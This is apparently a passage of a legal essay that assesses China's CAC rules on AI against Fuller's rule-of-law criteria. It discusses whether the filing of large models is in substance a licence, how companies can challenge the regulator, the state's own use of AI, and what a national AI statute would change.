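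Jia (2024) argues in *Authoritarian Privacy* that China's leaders adopted privacy law to present themselves as guardians against intrusive companies, individuals and even local governments, which could soften criticism of the central government's own surveillance. They could have had the same motive for the rules on deepfakes. But rules adopted for that reason may still protect people, such as a woman whose face appears in a fake video.

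### Fuller's eight tests

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller offered a more detailed standard in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He argued that rules should be general, public, clear, consistent, prospective, possible to obey and reasonably stable, and that officials should apply them as written. These eight requirements are suitable for assessing China because they don't presuppose elections or a particular list of rights. But a government can meet them all and still pursue bad ends, as Fuller's critic H. L. A. Hart pointed out. A precisely drafted censorship rule, for example, could meet all eight.

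The AI rules do well on generality. They apply to classes of providers rather than named companies, and a start-up faces the same pass marks as Alibaba. The regulator's impartiality is less certain. Creemers notes that the CAC oversees the China Internet Investment Fund, which takes "golden shares" (small stakes with special rights) in major digital businesses. The CAC may therefore regulate a company in which its own fund has a stake.

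The CAC's record on publicity is mixed. It publishes its rules, usually after releasing a draft. It released the draft algorithm provisions on 27 August 2021 and accepted comments until 26 September, according to DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions (Draft for Comment)* (2021). But Horsley found that some of its comment periods were shorter than the usual 30 days, and that it published no yearly rule-making agenda, although State Council regulations call for one. More seriously, the CAC has not published the questions it asks when it examines a large model, or its reasons for failing one.

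Some rules are clearer than others. A company can measure whether its label is tall enough. The companion rules are less exact, though a University of Cologne blog post describes their scope as narrowly drawn. Statutes can be vague too. Article 24 of the Personal Information Protection Law lets people demand an explanation of automated decisions that greatly affect them. In *算法透明层次论*, an article on levels of algorithmic transparency, An Jincheng (2023) calls the provision too general and abstract to answer some key questions.

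Agencies' duties overlap more often than their rules contradict each other. Sheng Xiaobao, Liu Jinming and Yao Qian (2026), who work at a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, acknowledge that the police, the CAC and the industry ministry have unclear and overlapping duties over AI-generated content, which weakens supervision. A company can usually satisfy all three agencies, though doing so costs money, so the rules aren't inconsistent in Fuller's strict sense. But overlap can also delay rules. According to Creemers, few data protection regulations appeared because of years of rivalry between the CAC and the Ministry of Public Security.

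On paper, the AI rules apply only to future conduct. The Interim Measures on generative AI took effect about a month after publication, and the companion rules after about three months. The worst example of the CAC acting first and legislating later comes from outside AI. On 2 July 2021 it opened a cybersecurity review of the ride-hailing company DiDi, two days after DiDi had raised 4.4 billion dollars in New York. As Horsley recounts, existing law did not appear to require a review of a foreign listing. Eight days after opening the review, the CAC published a draft rule that would require one.

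Regulators dropped the clearest example of an impossible duty, a requirement that developers guarantee true training data and accurate output, before it became law. The duty to explain an algorithm is harder to assess. An thinks progress in explainable AI has made transparency technically possible, but he distinguishes models that people can understand directly from explanations produced afterwards. A company can offer an explanation of a large language model's answer afterwards, but nobody can yet read the model's full reasoning from its billions of parameters. The law doesn't make clear how much explanation is enough.

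As for stability, the CAC has mostly added new rules instead of rewriting old ones. The 2022 algorithm provisions and the "interim" measures of 2023 are still in force. Enforcement has changed faster than the rules. Angela Huyue Zhang describes a sweeping crackdown on technology companies between 2020 and 2022, after which the government turned to reviving the economy and eased regulation. Much of that change did not appear in the published rules.

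The rule of law requires officials to apply rules as written, and China's do so more reliably in routine cases than in political ones. The warnings and correction orders that ByteDance received over its labels in April 2026 were ordinary penalties for an identified breach. DiDi's review, by contrast, lasted more than a year, although the rules set a general period of 45 days, or up to three and a half months in contested cases. The CAC then fined the company 1.2 billion dollars and withheld the full decision on grounds of national security. An example involving AI comes from Angela Huyue Zhang, who cites a report that by February 2023 the authorities had told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT on their platforms. China had no rule on generative AI at the time, and the deep synthesis provisions, then a few weeks old, did not ban foreign models.

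### Is the filing of a model a licence?

The filing of large models is the hardest test of whether officials follow their own rules. A departmental rule may not create a licence. If the examination involved in filing amounts to a licence, it lacks a proper legal basis unless a higher-ranking norm provides for it.

Chinese scholars disagree about what filing is, even for ordinary algorithms. Liu Tianlong (2025) sorts their answers into four groups in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善*, an article on the duty to file algorithms.

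| What filing might be | The argument for it | What follows for the company |
|---|---|---|
| A licence | An unfiled algorithm can't enter the market | It must wait for approval |
| An official confirmation | The state vouches publicly that the algorithm met the requirements | It gains standing with users |
| A notification | The provider only supplies information | The office must accept complete papers |
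| A factual act | The office collects and stores information without changing anyone's rights | It remains open to later inspection |

Liu prefers the last answer. He argues that officials check only the form of the filed documents, and that a true licence would raise a barrier to new technology. But he also wants strict review and firm approval before launch, which would turn filing into the licence he rejects. He cites the time limit in the algorithm provisions to support filing before launch, though those provisions let providers file afterwards.

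Wang Youhai has a better test for telling the two apart. A filing duty requires people to supply information but doesn't forbid the activity in the meantime, whereas a licence lifts a ban. Filing an ordinary algorithm is therefore a notification, but a large model's filing is in substance a licence, because the developer can't open the model to the public until it has passed the officials' tests. Angela Huyue Zhang reached the same conclusion from the security assessment alone, and described China as the only country that requires a licence to launch such services.

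The regulators' best reply is that the drafters of the Interim Measures evidently thought filing and licensing were different things. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing, while Article 23 separately requires providers to obtain any licence prescribed by a statute or administrative regulation. This is a good textual argument, but it can't justify an examination that the text doesn't describe.

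The removal of ChatGPT apps in July 2023 is weaker evidence than it may seem. According to Xie and Zhao of Han Kun, the app store told developers that they needed permits "including" one from the industry ministry. A State Council regulation has long required commercial internet services to hold a licence, so the store may have meant that licence as well as the new filing.

Whether filing counts as a licence matters because the Administrative Licensing Law protects applicants. An agency must publish its conditions, normally decide within 20 working days (extendable by ten, and not counting time for tests), and give written reasons for a refusal. A start-up that applies in March might still be retraining its model in August without knowing which answers failed. If filing is a licence, the company can demand reasons and question whether the CAC had the power to create it. If filing is a notification,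 the office should have accepted the complete papers months earlier. Either classification would help the company, so leaving the question unsettled mainly benefits the regulator.

### Can a company know that it runs a public-opinion service?

A company can rely only on the CAC's 2018 definition to determine whether it runs a public-opinion service. In its guide to algorithm filing, *企业如何正确认识算法备案？*, the law firm Guantao advises companies to read this definition broadly. In the firm's experience, any service that provides information to the public may qualify.

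A museum might want a phone guide that answers visitors' questions about its paintings. Visitors can't post comments or see one another's questions, so the guide has no obvious power to mobilise anyone. But if the museum builds it as a mini-app inside WeChat, it falls into a category that the 2018 rules list by name. If it is a separate app, the museum has to decide whether a chatbot that talks to one person at a time is a "channel" for public opinion. The museum's lawyer would probably recommend filing in either case.

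Vagueness isn't always a fault. Fuller himself accepted that law may rely on common-sense standards, and every legal system uses words such as "reasonable". Courts and agencies make such words clearer by publishing decisions that explain them. The CAC's published lists of services that have filed show who thought they were covered, but the CAC doesn't publish reasoned decisions about who isn't covered.

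The test is clear enough for a video platform or a general chatbot, but too vague for the museum. Liu would add factors such as the level of risk and the connection with the public interest, but these would make the answer even less predictable. A threshold based on the number of users would be clearer, and the companion rules already use one, requiring a new assessment at 100,000 monthly users. But a small service can spread something dangerous quickly, which may be why the CAC prefers an open-ended test.

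### Challenging the regulator

A company that disagrees with an ordinary agency's decision can ask for administrative reconsideration, an internal appeal that usually goes to a higher authority. If a ministry made the decision, the first appeal goes to the ministry itself. The company can then sue or ask the State Council for a final ruling.

It is unclear how far this applies to the CAC. When Horsley examined its website in 2022, people could use it only to report a breach of Party discipline or write to the director's mailbox. She found no lawsuit against the central CAC. In 2019 a court held that the Harbin city internet office was not an administrative organ that people could sue. In 2020 the Shanghai office was sued, apparently did not dispute that it could be, and won on other grounds. The CAC issued new enforcement procedures in 2023, so its penalties now rest on fuller rules than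 those Horsley examined. A company that loses a security review under the Data Security Law still cannot appeal, because the statute makes the decision final.

Even if a court accepts the case, it can't annul a departmental rule. Under the Administrative Litigation Law, a plaintiff may ask the court to examine a normative document that a decision is based on, but not a departmental rule. ByteDance could therefore have asked a court to examine the labelling measures, which are only a normative document, but not the Interim Measures, which are a departmental rule.

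A court can, however, refuse to apply an unlawful rule in the case before it. The Supreme People's Court published a model for lower courts in 2012, Guiding Case No. 5. A salt bureau in Suzhou had punished a company for moving industrial salt without a transport permit. A local government rule required the permit, but no statute or administrative regulation did. The court hearing the case refused to apply the rule and annulled the penalty. A developer could use the same argument against the requirement to file large models, though a judge might find it harder to rule against the CAC than against a local salt bureau.

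The legislature's "recording and review" system is little help, because the public can't use it to challenge departmental rules. A company can write to the State Council to suggest a review, but it can't compel an answer on the merits. Reviewers also tend to be cautious. In *备案审查的国家治理功能*, an article on what the legislature's review system contributes to governance, Wang Liwan (2024) describes a principle of restraint, under which reviewers vary the intensity of their review and support the rule-makers while supervising them. He considers this a strength because it leaves lower authorities room to experiment, but it also means that reviewers start with some sympathy for the rule-makers when a company complains.

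No court or reviewing body is known to have annulled or refused to apply an AI rule. Companies have good reason not to challenge the rules, because they will need the same regulator's approval for their next model. Courts have dealt with the rules mostly in private disputes such as the Ultraman case, where judges used them as evidence of a company's fault.

### The state's own use of AI

The main AI rules apply to services offered to the public, whoever runs them. The wording of the Interim Measures would cover a city government that opens a chatbot to residents, but not a police force that uses AI internally to pick out suspects.

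Chinese scholars have written a good deal about this gap. *算法行政：文献述评与研究展望* (Liu Te, Zheng Yueping and Cao Mengbing, 2024) reviews research on algorithms in public administration and mentions their use in policing and criminal justice. The risks it lists include opaque systems, bias, dependence on the technology and weaker democratic accountability. In *算法行政的风险场景及其法律规制*, Hao Zhibin (2023) warns of challenges to both the exercise of power and the protection of rights. He wants a single legal framework for citizens' rights, the state's power and the private power of the companies that supply the algorithms. This is sensible, because a police force may not understand a system it has bought.

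Some rules do bind state bodies. The Personal Information Protection Law limits their handling of personal information to what their statutory duties require. But if they break it, the usual consequence is an order from a superior body and discipline for the officials responsible, while companies face large fines. A State Council regulation in force since April 2025 restricts where public-security cameras may be installed. In 2022 the Supreme People's Court clearly told judges that AI may assist them but never decide a case, though this is a limit the courts set for themselves.

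In *What's Behind China's Laws to Protect Privacy?* (Jia and Sacks), the policy researcher Samm Sacks says outside observers have the impression that China has a "split identity" on privacy, with rules limiting how companies handle citizens' data. The AI rules are similarly divided. They require companies to label synthetic faces, but none of them gives people the right to learn that police software has matched their face.

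Some scholars want an AI law to close part of the gap. In the Beihang discussion, Yang Jianjun of Northwest University of Political Science and Law called for limits on AI in law enforcement. He would ban the use of faces or fingerprints to make certain evaluations of individuals, as well as systems that give people social ratings or monitor their emotions at work and in schools. Zheng Zhifeng notes that the 2024 draft he discusses has special provisions on AI in administration, the courts and social credit. Version 2.0 of Zhou Hui's Model Law adds duties for state organs, but also encourages them to adopt AI early as an example to others. Han Xuzhi would exclude military AI from the law because the armed forces could hardly report to a civilian regulator.

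### What a statute would change

A statute could fix the defect in the licensing of large models by authorising the licensing. Version 2.0 of the Model Law, which Zhou outlines in the same discussion, would require a permit for activities on the negative list and a filing for other providers above a certain number of users. Smaller providers and companies that only develop AI would need neither. Once officials had written the list, companies would at least know which procedure applied to them.

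Angela Huyue Zhang gives another reason to prefer a statute. More powerful institutions take part in making a higher-ranking law, so passing one is a more credible sign of settled policy. She recalls that American negotiators pressed China to change its national laws for this reason during the trade war of 2018 to 2020. Her argument is about predictability, which even a harsh statute can provide.

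A higher legal rank would not by itself limit discretion. The legislature gave the CAC powers in three statutes between 2016 and 2021, but Horsley still found it less transparent than an ordinary ministry. She noticed that the Personal Information Protection Law in places refers to "CAC provisions" instead of using the usual term for departmental rules, which may have created a separate kind of norm with unclear limits. The 2023 amendment of the Legislation Law probably removed doubts about the CAC's power to make rules, but not about who can review them.

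The most useful clauses would therefore concern the CAC's legal status and procedures. A statute could state that the CAC is an administrative organ whenever it acts under the AI law, so that no court could repeat the Harbin ruling. It could also require the CAC to give written reasons whenever it fails a model, and set a deadline for the decision. Without such clauses, an AI law would mostly give the CAC's existing discretion a higher legal rank and increase the fines.

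Defenders of the present system answer that flexible rules have served companies and users well. Their best evidence is the generative AI measures, because regulators softened the April 2023 draft after public comments. Kawashima (2025), a law professor at Kobe University, calls this a sudden turn. Wang and colleagues see a similar benefit in pilot projects, which let regulators revise their rules gradually as they learn. Companies have filed more than a thousand services, which suggests that they can work under the resulting rules. If the draft had been a rigid statute, they might still be waiting for the legislature to correct it.

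The reply is convincing about companies as long as the government wants the industry to grow. The CAC did not have to accept the comments, and it could tighten the measures again as quickly as it relaxed them. ByteDance's news app, Toutiao, was popular, but in April 2018 it temporarily disappeared from Chinese app stores over inappropriate content, and the authorities had it add human oversight to bring its recommendations into line with socialist values.

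There is less evidence that users have done well. Angela Huyue Zhang saw little protection for the public in the Interim Measures and warned that a lenient regulator might not react to new dangers until it was too late. The labelling and companion rules have since given users more protection, but a user who thinks the CAC has failed to enforce them has even fewer ways to challenge it than a company does.
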